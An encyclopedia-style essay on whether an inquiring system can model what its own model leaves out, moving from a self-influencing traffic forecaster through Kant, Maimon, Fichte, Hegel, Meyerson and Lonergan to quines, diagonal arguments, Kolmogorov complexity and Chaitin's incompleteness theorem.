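# The blind-spot problem: can an inquiring system model the inputs that its own model leaves out?

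## What the question asks

The blind-spot problem is the question of whether an inquiring system can model the inputs that its own model leaves out. An inquiring system (C. West Churchman used the term in 1971) is anything that takes in data and forms beliefs, predictions or proofs from them, such as a person, a science, a formal theory or a computer program. The remainder is whatever in the data the system's concepts, rules or hypotheses do not account for. Some remainders can be resolved by further inquiry, but a blind spot is a remainder that the system misses because of how it works. The problem is harder when the system itself is part of what it misses. It appears in the theory of knowledge, the study of random sequences, Bayesian statistics, logic and research on artificial agents, mostly under other names.

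### A forecaster with only coins

Suppose a forecaster publishes, every morning, a probability that traffic will jam a certain bridge that day. Its hypothesis class, the set of possible data sources to which it gives some weight, contains only coins. Under each hypothesis, the bridge jams with the same chance every day, whatever happened on other days. The forecaster starts with no opinion about which coin is right, counts the jams, and publishes something close to their frequency so far. But drivers read the forecast, and some stay away when it is high. Let the true chance of a jam be 0.9 − 0.5*p* when the published forecast is *p*. The bridge then jams on nine days in ten when the forecast is 0, and on four days in ten when it is 1.

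The forecast drifts towards 0.6 and settles there, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. This is a fixed point, a value that a function maps to itself, so the forecast stays true after it is announced. From then on the bridge jams on about 60 percent of days, and the record contains almost no evidence against a coin with a bias of 0.6. The forecasts are accurate, but every hypothesis in the class is false, because each implies that a forecast of 0.2 would not have changed the chance of a jam, when it would have raised it to 0.8.

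This forecaster's model can leave out an input in four ways, which are easy to confuse. One is that the input is *underivable* from the system's concepts. The idea of a coin with a bias of 0.6 doesn't imply that the bridge jammed on Tuesday, let alone what it was like to sit in the jam. Even if the coin hypothesis were exactly true, the forecaster couldn't work out that fact and would have to receive it as input.

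The whole record, written as ones and zeros, raises a different difficulty. If the record really comes from a coin with a bias of 0.6, the best possible code needs on average about 0.97 binary digits per day, so the right hypothesis shortens a record of 1,000 days to about 971 digits. Those digits are almost certainly *incompressible*, meaning that even a richer hypothesis would not give an appreciably shorter description. A bridge that jammed every day would produce a record with a very short description, but the forecaster would still have had to learn that it jams by observing the road.

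Suppose now that traffic is lighter at weekends. A forecaster with seven coins, one for each day of the week, would soon learn this pattern, but a forecaster whose every hypothesis is a single coin cannot. The pattern is *out of class*, which violates realizability, the assumption that the true source of the data is somewhere in the learner's hypothesis class.

The drivers' reaction is also out of class, but unlike the weekends, it is *self-caused*. Widening the class to include hypotheses on which the chance of a jam depends on the forecast solves only part of the problem. The forecaster can then learn how drivers react, but to predict tomorrow's traffic it needs tomorrow's forecast, which is what it is trying to compute. In this example, it can solve an equation for a probability that stays correct after drivers react, and publish 0.6. But if it can announce only "jam" or "no jam", and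 the drivers always bring about the opposite, neither announcement can come true.

### Knowing that, knowing what, and knowing that nothing more is there

A forecaster that models every day as a flip of the same coin might test its record and find that quiet days come in pairs more often than any such coin would produce. It then knows that its model leaves something out. It needs the idea of a weekend to identify what is missing, and the failed test does not provide that idea, because many other patterns would have caused the same failure. Showing that nothing more remains to explain once the model includes weekends is a further task, and usually a harder one. A long run of unsuccessful searches for another pattern is evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

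With the self-caused remainder, the forecaster may not even discover that something is missing. As long as it publishes 0.6, the jams look like tosses of a coin with a fixed 60 percent chance of a jam. To detect its own influence, it would have to publish some forecasts that it believes to be wrong. The bridge would then jam on 80 percent of days with a forecast of 0.2 but only 45 percent of days with a forecast of 0.9, a difference that a coin with fixed odds could not explain.

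There is also a trap in the wording of general claims about the limits of knowledge. "Every act of knowing leaves something out" sounds much like "there is something that every act of knowing leaves out". With *a* for acts, *x* for things and *O*(*a*, *x*) for "*a* leaves out *x*", the two claims are

$$\forall a\,\exists x\; O(a,x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists x\,\forall a\; O(a,x).$$

The claim on the right implies the one on the left, but not the reverse. Suppose a forecaster makes a forecast each morning. Monday's forecast uses data that do not yet include its own effect. By Tuesday the data include that effect, but not the effect of Tuesday's forecast. Each forecast therefore omits its own effect, but a later forecast includes it. Similarly, each human eye has a blind spot that the other eye usually covers. To establish the stronger claim, one has to show that every act omits the same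 input, for example because all the acts rely on the same limited instrument. A forecaster that only ever has single coins will always miss the weekends.

### The regress argument and the self-printing program

A popular argument is meant to settle the question for self-knowledge. A complete model of a system, held inside that system, would have to include a model of the model, which would have to include a model of that, and so on without end. A finite system has no room for this, so it cannot model itself completely.

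Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, present the argument as what they call a proof sketch. They define an agent as aware of something if it both observes and predictively models that thing. If a process were aware of itself, they reason, the awareness would be part of the process, so the process would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on without end. Finite resources would then have to produce infinitely many results. They conclude that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of, as long as its resources are limited and every process uses at least some minimum amount of them.

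That inference needs a further argument, because every process could leave something out without any one thing being left out by all of them. For example, two processes might each be aware of the other but not of itself, so neither would go unobserved. Brcic and Yampolskiy respond by treating the linked processes as one larger process, which cannot be aware of itself either. They leave open whether awareness can be circular in this way at all, except perhaps between trivial processes.

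The more serious trouble is in the regress. It assumes that each level of the self-model takes up a fresh piece of the system, and for descriptions of a program's text that is false. Consider this instruction:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who carries it out ends up with the same line. The line contains one quoted copy of its opening phrase, with no smaller copy inside that one. None is necessary, because the phrase is used once as an instruction and once as the text the instruction operates on. Programmers call a program that works this way a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It prints its full source code without looking it up anywhere.

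Quines are a special case of a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, his second recursion theorem. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) presents it for any programming language that meets a few standard conditions. Write [*p*](*x*, *d*) for the output of program *p* on inputs *x* and *d*. Then for every program *p* there is a program *p*\* such that, for every input *d*,

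$$[p^*](d) = [p](p^*, d).$$

So for anything a program can do with a program's complete text, some program does the same with its own text. If *p* returns its first input, *p*\* prints its own text. If *p* checks whether its two inputs are the same, *p*\* checks whether its input is its own text. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton from the theorem in the same way, starting from a procedure that builds a machine from a description.

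In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert considers a universe whose course a computer could calculate and which can itself contain any computer. He uses Kleene's theorem to prove that such a universe can simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation. The result is the endless nesting of simulations that the regress argument treats as absurd, but a single finite program generates it. The computer needs memory that can be extended by any finite amount, as often as required. Wolpert claims only that this is logically possible, and leaves aside whether the known laws of physics allow it.

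The regress argument therefore fails to prove that no finite system can hold a complete description of itself. However, Kleene's theorem provides only a system's code, not its current state or future output.

The state of a running program includes everything in its memory. Suppose the memory has 1,000 binary cells, and the program uses 900 of them to keep an exact record of all 1,000. The 900 cells have 2<sup>900</sup> possible settings and the full memory has 2<sup>1000</sup>, so many different states would have to share one record, even if the program used quotation to describe itself. The program may still be able to read any single cell. It may also copy its whole state to an outside disk, but the copy will describe a past state by the time the program reads it.

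A program that has its own code can find its output by running it, but this generally takes as long as it would for anyone else. Rice's theorem rules out a universal shortcut. If some programs' behaviour has a given property and other programs' behaviour lacks it, no program can decide from the text of any arbitrary program, in every case, whether its behaviour has that property. Individual programs are often easy to predict (a quine, for example, prints its own code). A system's code does not contain the data it takes in from outside, so the forecaster could know all of its source code and still learn nothing from it about the drivers.

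Part of Brcic and Yampolskiy's claim therefore still holds. Their notion of awareness requires a predictive model simpler than the process it models, and a quine reproduces its own text without predicting anything.

### The diagonal argument

Proofs that a system must miss something seldom rely on the regress. Most use a diagonal argument, which builds something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. For example, suppose three programs each read the source code of all three and answer yes or no to each.

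| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | **yes** | no | no |
| Program B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Program C | no | yes | **no** |

The answers on the diagonal are yes, yes, no. Reversing each one gives no, no, yes. This new row differs from program A's row on the text of A, from B's on the text of B, and from C's on the text of C, so it belongs to none of them. Three rows could be checked by inspection, but the method is valuable because it also works on an infinite list.

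The diagonal argument applies to Alan Turing's halting problem. All possible programs can be listed, so a program that computed the reversed diagonal would have to be on the list. This is not yet a contradiction, because some programs run for ever on some texts and leave their cells blank. But if a program could always determine which cells are blank, one could fill each blank with "no", reverse the diagonal, and obtain a program that is missing from the list of all programs. That is impossible, so no program can determine in every case whether another will halt. In Yanofsky's version in American Scientist (2016), the contradiction comes from a program that gives the wrong answer about whether it will itself halt.

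The mathematician F. William Lawvere found in 1969 that many such proofs share one form, which he set out in category theory, an abstract language for structures and the maps between them. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, restates it with plain sets and functions. Let *f*(*s*, *t*) be the answer of item *t* when applied to item *s*, and let α be some way of changing answers. The altered diagonal is

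$$g(t) = \alpha(f(t,t)).$$

If *g* were on the list as item *t*₀, then *f*(*t*₀, *t*₀) would equal *g*(*t*₀), which is α(*f*(*t*₀, *t*₀)). So α would leave that answer unchanged. But α swaps yes and no, which changes every answer, so *g* is not on the list.

The argument also works in reverse. If the altered diagonal is certain to be on the list, then α must have a fixed point. This reverse form gives the sentence behind Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and Kleene's recursion theorem, which in turn gives the self-printing program. The original form gives Turing's result and Georg Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members. The same argument therefore leads to both the best-known limits on what programs can find out about programs and the best-known example of a program that has a complete description of itself.

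Setting this up requires little structure. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) notes that Lawvere assumed more than his proof needed, and that being able to form pairs is enough. *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (2021) assumes even less. Its setting corresponds to a logic in which premises can't be ignored or reordered.

The proof works even without the diagonal. In the table, we can instead reverse A's answer on B's text, B's answer on C's text and C's answer on A's text. The result is yes, yes, yes, which again matches no row, even though no program has read its own text. For this reason, Yanofsky asks whether self-reference really plays a role in these theorems, but leaves the question unanswered.

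The argument proves that a row is missing and also shows how to construct it, which matters for the blind-spot problem. Anyone who has the full table can write the missing row down and add it as a fourth program. The longer list then lacks a different row, which they can add in the same way. Every such list therefore omits some row, although each row appears in some list.

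## The given that concepts cannot derive

The forecaster can work out the missing row of a diagonal argument, but has to observe Tuesday's traffic jam. Philosophers have argued since the 1780s about whether knowledge will always depend on such observations, or does so only because our concepts are still too poor.

### Why no concept picks out its own datum

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant divided knowledge into form and matter. The mind supplies the form, including space and time, in which people perceive everything, and a short list of basic concepts, such as substance and cause, which he called categories. Sensation supplies the matter, such as the noise of horns and the sight of brake lights. Object-knowledge, meaning knowledge of something through concepts applied to it, needs both, because the categories need sensations to apply to, and a person with only sensations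 would not yet have an object in mind.

This explains how people can know, before they look, that tomorrow's traffic will occupy some place and time, and that whatever happens will have a cause. But they can't say whether there will be a jam. A forecaster could add detail, such as a jam at a quarter past eight behind a blue lorry with a flat tyre. However long the description gets, it only describes a possible morning and doesn't settle whether that morning will occur. Kant made the same point about money. The concept of a hundred thalers (silver coins) has the same content whether or not the coins exist. So no concept determines which datum arrives.

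The Lithuanian philosopher Salomon Maimon, who Kant said had understood the *Critique* better than any of its other critics, thought the problem went deeper. Kant had asked by what right people apply concepts to experience (*quid juris*), not whether they do (*quid facti*). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solomon Maimon (1753—1800)*, Maimon objected that if concepts and sensations come from two radically different sources, nothing explains why they should fit together. Kant had used time as the link, because both relate to it, but Maimon thought this assumed the connection it was supposed to justify.

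It did not help to trace sensations to "things in themselves", meaning things as they are apart from anyone's experience. By Kant's own rules, nobody can know such things and the concept of a cause applies only within experience, so it is hard to see how they could cause sensations.

Maimon's solution was to deny that the given is foreign to concepts. Like Gottfried Leibniz and Christian Wolff before him, he treated sensation as a confused form of conceptual thought, and he modelled his account on the differential calculus. If *y* = *x*² and *x* grows by a small amount *h*, then *y* grows by 2*xh* + *h*², and the ratio of the second increase to the first is 2*x* + *h*. As *h* shrinks towards zero, so do both increases, but their ratio approaches the definite value 2*x*. A relation can therefore be exact even where no visible magnitude is left. Maimon supposed that sensible qualities arise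 from similar elements, which he called differentials. Each one is a rule for producing an object. The translators' *Note on the Translation* explains the wording "rule by which something arises". On this view, a finite mind experiences the red of an apple in place of a rule that it does not grasp. An infinite understanding would grasp all the rules and receive nothing from outside.

The encyclopedia illustrates this with a triangle. Its sides might measure 3, 4 and 5 centimetres, or 3, 4 and 5 rods, or 9, 12 and 15 inches, and one rule gives the angles and proportions of all three. But the rule does not determine which of these triangles someone has drawn, or whether anyone has drawn one. An infinite understanding would have to know that too, and a finite mind cannot work it out from the rule. Scholars disagree about whether Maimon took the infinite understanding to be real or only a goal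 that knowledge approaches. If it is only a goal, the given may keep shrinking, but no human inquirer gets rid of it. Even a complete answer to the question of right would show only that concepts *can* apply to experience, and Maimon treated whether they do as a separate, sceptical question.

### What Fichte left underived

Johann Gottlieb Fichte wanted to derive all of Kant's forms from a single principle. He called this principle the I, meaning the free activity of reason and not any particular person. Kant had taken his categories from the kinds of judgment listed in traditional logic, and Fichte asked how anyone could know that this was the right list.

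In his 1902 doctoral thesis, the philosopher Emil Lask claimed that by 1797/98 Fichte had recognised a *hiatus irrationalis*, an irrational gap between the necessary conditions for anything to be intelligible and the contingent facts of existence. On this reading, reason could derive the categories, but no category accounts for the uniqueness of each individual thing. Lask believed that Fichte then coined the word "facticity" for the bruteness of contingent facts.

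His main evidence was a passage in which Fichte says that one can derive the need for *some* limitation of the I, but not the specific character of that limitation, and that all derivation ends there. It appears wholly contingent that a rational being is human, and is this particular human. Lask also cited an 1804 lecture about an irrational gap between an object of inexplicable origin and our projection of it.

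Bruno (2021), in *Hiatus Irrationalis*, argues that Lask misread both texts. He separates *formal* facticity, such as a list of categories that reason must simply accept, from *material* facticity, the brute particularity of individual things. Fichte wanted to eliminate the formal kind, because a philosophy that rests on an unexplained list is not a system. The passage of 1797/98 concludes an argument that our general capacity to be affected by things comes from the I. Bruno says derivation ends there because nothing deeper could explain that capacity, least of all a thing in itself. In the 1804 lectures, the gap lies between the existence of the I, as given in intuition, and its essence, as projected in thought. In the next lecture, Fichte calls the gap "in essence nothing at all" and demands a principle that removes it.

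Bruno is convincing about the word "facticity". Fichte said that reason must master and expunge facticity, which would be an odd way to describe a limit he had accepted. But this correction does little to close the gap itself. Bruno grants that deriving the forms would leave the particularity of individuals unaddressed, and argues that Fichte did not see this as a threat. He also finds the same dependence in Fichte's system of 1794/95. There the I determines the form of "not-A", its opposition to A, but nobody can know what not-A is without already being acquainted with A. Fichte had therefore assumed matter from the start and never derived it, so its underivability was not something he discovered in 1797/98.

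Lask later went further than the view he had read into Fichte. He argued in 1911 that people can tell the categories apart only by the material they apply to, so even these forms depend on something given. The young Martin Heidegger agreed, and wrote that "facticities can only be pointed out".

### Simplifying concepts and the bare "this"

Heinrich Rickert, who supervised both Lask and Heidegger, held that concepts make reality manageable by leaving most of it out. He described reality as a continuum in which no two parts are exactly alike and nothing has sharp edges, so a complete description of even a short stretch of road would never end. Mathematics keeps the continuity and ignores the differences in quality, while ordinary classification keeps some of the differences and draws boundaries that do not exist in reality. According to *Knowledge and Reality*, a study of his philosophy, Rickert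 rejected the view that concepts are pictures of sense impressions. On his view, the omissions are therefore not flaws, just as leaving the glint on every windscreen out of a traffic record does not make forecasts worse.

However, an inquirer can change what it selects. One forecaster ignores the colour of the cars, but another could record it, so selection alone does not put any particular thing beyond all concepts. Rickert's point becomes a permanent limit only when combined with Kant's point that even a forecaster with the concept of red must still look to find out whether the next car is red.

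G. W. F. Hegel had already attacked the idea of something that concepts cannot reach at all. In the first chapter of the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he considers someone who claims to know a thing directly, before any description, as "this", here and now. If this person writes down at night that "now is night", the note is false by noon. "Now" applies to every moment, "here" to every place and "this" to every thing, so someone who says "this" has used one of the most general concepts there are and has not said which thing they mean. Pointing doesn't help much, because a finger indicates a region that contains many places, and the moment has passed before the gesture is over. Hegel concluded that this kind of knowledge is the poorest, although it seems to be the richest.

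This reply works against anyone who claims that some item lies beyond all concepts, because giving an example of such an item classifies it. But Hegel's note also shows why the reply does not close Kant's gap. The word "now" has the same meaning at midnight as at noon, since it always picks out the time at which someone uses it. Yet the note is true at midnight and false at noon because it is dark outside only at midnight, and no analysis of the word "now" would reveal that.

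The Canadian philosopher Bernard Lonergan gave a laboratory example of the same dependence. In *Self-Affirmation of the Knower*, a draft chapter for his book *Insight* (1957), he imagines a theory that yields the formula *PV* = 64. Someone at a desk can calculate from it that *V* is 32 when *P* is 2, but to check this, they have to look at a needle on a dial. The report that *P* is about 2 is already a judgment made with concepts, and the experiment provides only the seeing. The seeing counts as evidence only once someone has described it, as a follower of Hegel could answer, but the description doesn't determine where the needle points.

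Hegel seems to have accepted this much. Wilhelm Traugott Krug had challenged the idealists to deduce the pen he was writing with. Hegel made fun of the request, and in his *Encyclopaedia of the Philosophical Sciences* he wrote that it was improper to expect philosophy to deduce contingent products of nature. Bruno reports that Lask classed Hegel as a rationalist whose derivations include "even the individual and smallest", which is hard to reconcile with that remark. Hegel's argument about "this" shows that people can name the gap and reason about it, but it does not deduce Krug's pen.

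### Facts that resist explanation

A fact that no one can derive from concepts may still have an explanation. Perhaps the bridge jammed on Tuesday because a lorry broke down, and the lorry broke down because a belt was worn. Each step relies on another fact that somebody had to observe. It is harder to know that the chain has ended in a fact with no explanation, because failing to find an explanation does not prove that none exists.

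Émile Meyerson, a chemist who turned to philosophy, thought that science regularly meets facts which it cannot explain, and he called them "irrationals". The argument of his *Identity and Reality* (1908) starts from an account of what explaining is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emile Meyerson (1859—1933)*, he held that scientists do more than find regularities. They explain a change by showing that what comes after it is, at bottom, the same as what came before. When hydrogen burns,

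$$2\mathrm{H}_2 + \mathrm{O}_2 \rightarrow 2\mathrm{H}_2\mathrm{O},$$

the four hydrogen atoms and two oxygen atoms on the left are all still there on the right, so the chemist can treat the fire as a rearrangement. Complete success would defeat the purpose. If everything afterwards were the same as before, nothing would have happened, and there would be no change left to explain.

Irrationals are the points where reality resists this treatment, and sensation is one of them. Physicists can identify a sound with a vibration of the air, but according to *Meyerson, Émile (1859–1933)*, sense qualities do not disappear just because mechanics gives them no place in the physical world. Meyerson also counted the action of one body on another as an irrational. If a moving ball strikes an equal ball at rest, the total momentum is the same before and after, but that identity does not explain how motion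 passes between them. The most general irrational was the principle named after Sadi Carnot, an early form of the second law of thermodynamics, which states that heat does not flow by itself from a colder body to a warmer one. The equations of mechanics would hold equally well if every motion ran backwards, but a cup of tea that has gone cold never warms up again by drawing its heat back from the room.

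Meyerson thought that nobody could list the irrationals in advance. This fits the rest of his theory, in which the urge to find identities belongs to the human mind, but only experience shows where it fails. He counted diversity itself as an irrational, so an inquirer can be sure that some irrationals exist, but not which facts they are. Later work has cast doubt on some of his candidates.

According to *Meyerson, Émile*, the philosopher Abel Rey objected that a future theory of motion might explain Carnot's principle mechanically. Ludwig Boltzmann had already supplied much of such an explanation in the 1870s. If each of 100 gas molecules can be in the left or the right half of a box, there are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible arrangements. Only one has every molecule on the left, but about 10<sup>29</sup> have exactly fifty on each side. A gas that starts on the left will therefore almost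 certainly spread out, even though each collision could equally well run in reverse. But the same counting, applied to the past, implies that the gas was probably more spread out earlier as well. To avoid this, physicists usually assume that the universe began in an extremely unlikely state. Rey was therefore largely right about the principle, but the explanation relies on a new brute fact about how the universe began.

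A claim of this kind failed more clearly in chemistry. C. D. Broad argued in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925) that nobody could deduce the properties of a chemical compound from those of its elements, however well they knew each element on its own. Two years later, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to calculate how two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. Broad also claimed that someone who knew the exact structure of ammonia and had unlimited powers of calculation still could not predict its smell. That claim has held up better. Some philosophers go further and call lived experience the blind spot of science as a whole.

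Sometimes a theory removes one brute fact and adds another. In Newton's physics, a body's resistance to being pushed is exactly proportional to the pull of gravity on it, but nothing in the theory explains why. Albert Einstein's general relativity explains it by having falling bodies follow the curvature of space and time. But the theory also moved the boundary between form and matter in a way Kant could not have foreseen. The geometry of space, which he had assigned to the mind, became something scientists have to measure. Meyerson concluded from the theory that the concept of space must come from experience.

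Léon Brunschvicg suggests a milder reading in *La philosophie d'Émile Meyerson*. He compares Meyerson's irrationals to the irrational magnitudes of mathematics, which the Pythagoreans discovered outside the domain of their numbers and which belong to a finer geometry. If he is right, a fact that resists one form of explanation may be fully intelligible in another.

### Proving that the expected answer does not exist

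Certainty is possible in the mathematical case. Robidoux's *Square root of two as an irrational number* explains that the Pythagoreans expected some small unit to fit a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of any square. If the side has length 1, the diagonal has length √2, so √2 would have to be a fraction. Some fractions come close. The square of 7/5 is 1.96, and the square of 99/70 is about 2.0002. But no number of near misses would show that no fraction equals √2.

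A short proof does. Suppose that √2 = *m*/*n*, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers with no common factor. Squaring both sides gives

$$m^2 = 2n^2,$$

so *m*² is even. The square of an odd number is odd, so *m* must be even too, and we can write it as 2*p*. Then 4*p*² = 2*n*², which means that

$$n^2 = 2p^2.$$

By the same reasoning *n* is even. But then *m* and *n* share the factor 2, which contradicts the assumption, so no such fraction exists.

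In *Insight Chapter 1 typescript fragment*, draft pages that he later replaced, Lonergan uses this proof to explain what he calls an inverse insight. An ordinary insight answers a question, while an inverse insight is an understanding of why the question, as conceived, cannot have an answer. The published book gives a variant that also covers other roots. If *m* and *n* have no common factor, then neither do *m*² and *n*², so *m*²/*n*² cannot be a whole number unless *n* is 1.

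Someone who follows the proof, unlike someone who has only tried many fractions, knows that nobody will ever find a fraction equal to √2. But the proof rules out only that form of answer. √2 is still the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1, and anyone can calculate it to as many decimal places as they like. The Pythagoreans had to give up the assumption that every length can be written as a fraction, but they would have been wrong to conclude that the diagonal has no length.

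Inverse insights are less secure in science than in mathematics. Lonergan's published examples include Newton's first law. Followers of Aristotle had asked what keeps a moving body in motion, and Newton held that steady motion in a straight line needs no such cause. No proof like the one for √2 supports this. Physicists accept it because the mechanics built on it works, and a better theory could reopen the question. An inquirer that treats a scientific fact as needing no explanation is in much the same position as Meyerson was with Carnot's principle.

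### What every explanation leaves out

Lonergan also held that some aspects of the data make no difference to any explanation in mathematics or the natural sciences, and he meant this to remain true even as theories change. He called these aspects the empirical residue. They are individuality, continuity, particular places and times, and the actual frequency of events.

His argument about individuality begins with two cars that leave an assembly line alike in every respect. Anyone who understands the first car understands the second in the same way, because a different understanding would require some difference in the data. So nothing in that understanding distinguishes one car from the other. The same holds for something unique, such as the whole evolution of life on Earth. An inquirer who observed it twice would understand it the same way both times, so the understanding does not consist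 in grasping *which* thing it is. This is Lask's problem of the individual again, but the argument for it no longer depends on whether anyone has completed a derivation.

The reasoning about place and time is similar. When the same experiment gives different results in two cities, scientists look for something present in only one of them rather than accept location as the explanation. If mere location made a difference, Lonergan argues, each place would have its own physics, and nobody could discover any of them, because no one can establish a physics from a single point at a single instant. Lonergan adds in *Insight Chapter 1, a version* that scientists everywhere can pool their results because mere location makes no difference.

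A case from 1914 supports Lonergan. Theodore Richards and Max Lembert found that lead from uranium ores had a lower atomic weight than ordinary lead, although chemists had thought that an element's atomic weight was constant. Isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, explained what might have seemed a brute fact about different mines. Uranium decays into a light isotope of lead, so the samples differed in composition as well as in origin. But Lonergan's principle could hardly have failed here, because whenever someone explains a difference between two places, a defender can say that the relevant factor was never mere place. The principle is therefore more useful as a methodological rule against stopping at "things are just like that here" than as a way to identify brute facts.

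Some items on Lonergan's list are also less secure than others. If two particles are individuals, there are four ways to place them in two boxes, and in two of these they share a box. For photons, the particles of light, exchanging the two does not produce a new arrangement, so there are only three arrangements, and the photons share a box in two of them. The two counts lead to different statistical predictions, and experiments on light agree with the second. Individuality still explains nothing, as Lonergan said, but we need evidence to establish that there is a fact about which particle is which.

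The draft's case for continuity is weaker. It places the continuum in the residue on the ground that no one can put its points in order. But the numbers on a line are already ordered by size. The diagonal argument proves that no one can pair them one-to-one with the counting numbers, and it does not follow that the continuum is unintelligible.

The actual frequency of events is the riskiest item. If a bridge has a 60 percent chance of a jam each day, it may jam on 63 days out of 100, and the probability does not explain the three extra jams. Lonergan would assign them to the residue. But the single-coin forecaster would put the quiet weekends there too, and stop looking for a reason. To rule out that mistake, it would have to know something about every pattern its record might contain. Proofs about random data are meant to provide that knowledge.

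## Random data and what can be proved about it

To prove that a record contains no further pattern, an inquirer needs a definition of pattern that covers even patterns nobody has thought of. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at one based on computer programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* *K*(*x*) of a string *x* of ones and zeros is the length in bits (binary digits) of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A string with no pattern has a complexity close to its length, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

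The number depends on the programming language, but any program will run in another language with an interpreter in front of it. Changing the language therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter, however long the string is.

### A model and a remainder

Most records are partly pattern and partly noise. A *two-part code* first states a model and then states whatever the model leaves open. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, and 1,000 tosses produce exactly 700 heads. The first part of the code gives the bias. To the nearest tenth there are eleven possible values, so four bits are enough. The second part lists the tosses in a code that gives likely outcomes shorter descriptions. In the best such code an outcome with probability *p* costs log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the list takes

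$$700 \times 0.5146 + 300 \times 1.7370 \approx 881 \text{ bits}.$$

The total is 885 bits, compared with 1,000 for a plain list. If the first part gave the bias as 0.6, the second part would grow to 912 bits. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total.

This code treats what the model fails to explain as 881 bits of noise, but doesn't explain why any particular toss came up tails. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes a similar split in astronomy, which separates a series of observations into a regular part, given by the laws of gravity and a few settings, and measurement errors. A bad model also gives a figure for what it fails to explain, but that figure can be wrong. The single-coin forecaster's figure for its traffic record would be too high because it would count the quiet weekends as noise.

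### Most strings have no pattern

There are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of 1,000 bits. To shorten one by more than 10 bits, we need a description of at most 989 bits, and the number of those is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{989} = 2^{990} - 1.$$

Each program describes at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 bit strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits. This holds for any length and in every programming language.

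The number of bits saved can also serve as evidence against the hypothesis that a fair coin produced the data, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. If a forecaster's code, chosen in advance, shortens a record by 115 bits, a fair coin had less than one chance in 2<sup>114</sup> of producing such a record.

Failing to shorten a record is much weaker evidence, because the forecaster may have tried the wrong codes. It could run every program shorter than the record, but some of them never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can identify those. If it knew that a fair coin had produced the record, it could be more than 99.9 percent sure that no program shortens it by more than 10 bits, but it is still trying to find out whether the source is a fair coin.

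### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin showed that there is a limit to how far the forecaster can prove that its record has no pattern. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a program can apply mechanically. For every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a number *c* such that the system cannot prove "*K*(*w*) > *c*" for any particular string *w*.

The proof adapts a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to the librarian G. G. Berry. "The smallest whole number that nobody can name in under twenty words" seems to name that number in twelve words. Chaitin replaced names with programs, which removes the vagueness about what counts as naming a number.

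1. Write a program that goes through all the system's proofs in order until it reaches one that ends in "*K*(*w*) > *c*" for some particular string *w*. The program then prints *w* and stops.
2. Most of this program is a fixed part that contains the axioms, the rules and the search procedure. Suppose the fixed part takes 10,000 bits. If *c* is 11,000, writing *c* down takes another 14 bits, so the whole program has about 10,014 bits.
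3. Suppose the system can prove "*K*(*w*) > 11,000" for some string. The program will then find such a proof and print the string it is about. That string therefore has a program of about 10,014 bits, and its complexity is below 11,000.
4. The system can follow a finite computation step by step, so it can also prove that the program prints this string. It can therefore prove both that the string's complexity exceeds 11,000 and that it does not, which is impossible for a consistent system.

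So the search never ends. The same reasoning applies to every larger *c*, because a larger number takes only a few more digits to write. Yet only finitely many programs have 11,000 bits or fewer, so all but finitely many strings have a higher complexity. The result is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) carries out the argument in Agda, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It treats each program as a number, so the programs up to a given length are the numbers below some limit.

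A system can therefore find a pattern in a string and prove that it is there by producing a short program that generates the string. It can also prove, by counting, that most long strings have no pattern. But it cannot prove that a particular string has none if that requires proving a complexity above its bound. For a record of a million fair coin tosses, the chance that the complexity is below 999,900 bits is less than 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, yet a system with a bound of 5,000 bits couldn't prove that it is above 5,000. Finzi and colleagues report that on typical machines the bound is often no more than a few thousand bits. The theorem neither rules out nor guarantees proofs that records shorter than the bound have no pattern.

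*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) adds that an algorithm can calculate a suitable bound for any such system, but no algorithm can produce, for every such system, a string whose complexity exceeds that bound. Tossing a fair coin a million times would almost certainly produce such a string. An inquirer can therefore be practically certain of having an example and still have no proof, whereas the Pythagoreans' inverse insight established that √2 itself is irrational.

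### What the bound measures

Chaitin suggested, as a broader lesson of the theorem, that ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, he states more precisely that a system with *N* bits of axioms cannot exhibit a specific object with complexity above *N* + *c*, where *c* is a constant. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) expresses the general idea as a condition on any way of weighing theories and sentences: no theorem may weigh more than the theory that proves it.

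Van Lambalgen (1989), in *Algorithmic information theory*, questioned whether Chaitin's approach sheds any new light on incompleteness. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, went further and argued that the bound does not measure the strength of a system. A huge, irregular list of equations such as 5 = 5 and 83 = 83 makes a complicated set of axioms, but they all follow from the short axiom that everything equals itself. Adding complicated definitions to a system also makes its axioms more complex, but its lowest possible bound stays the same because the definitions don't allow any new proofs about programs. The *N* + *c* formula gives a sufficient bound, which may be far above the lowest one.

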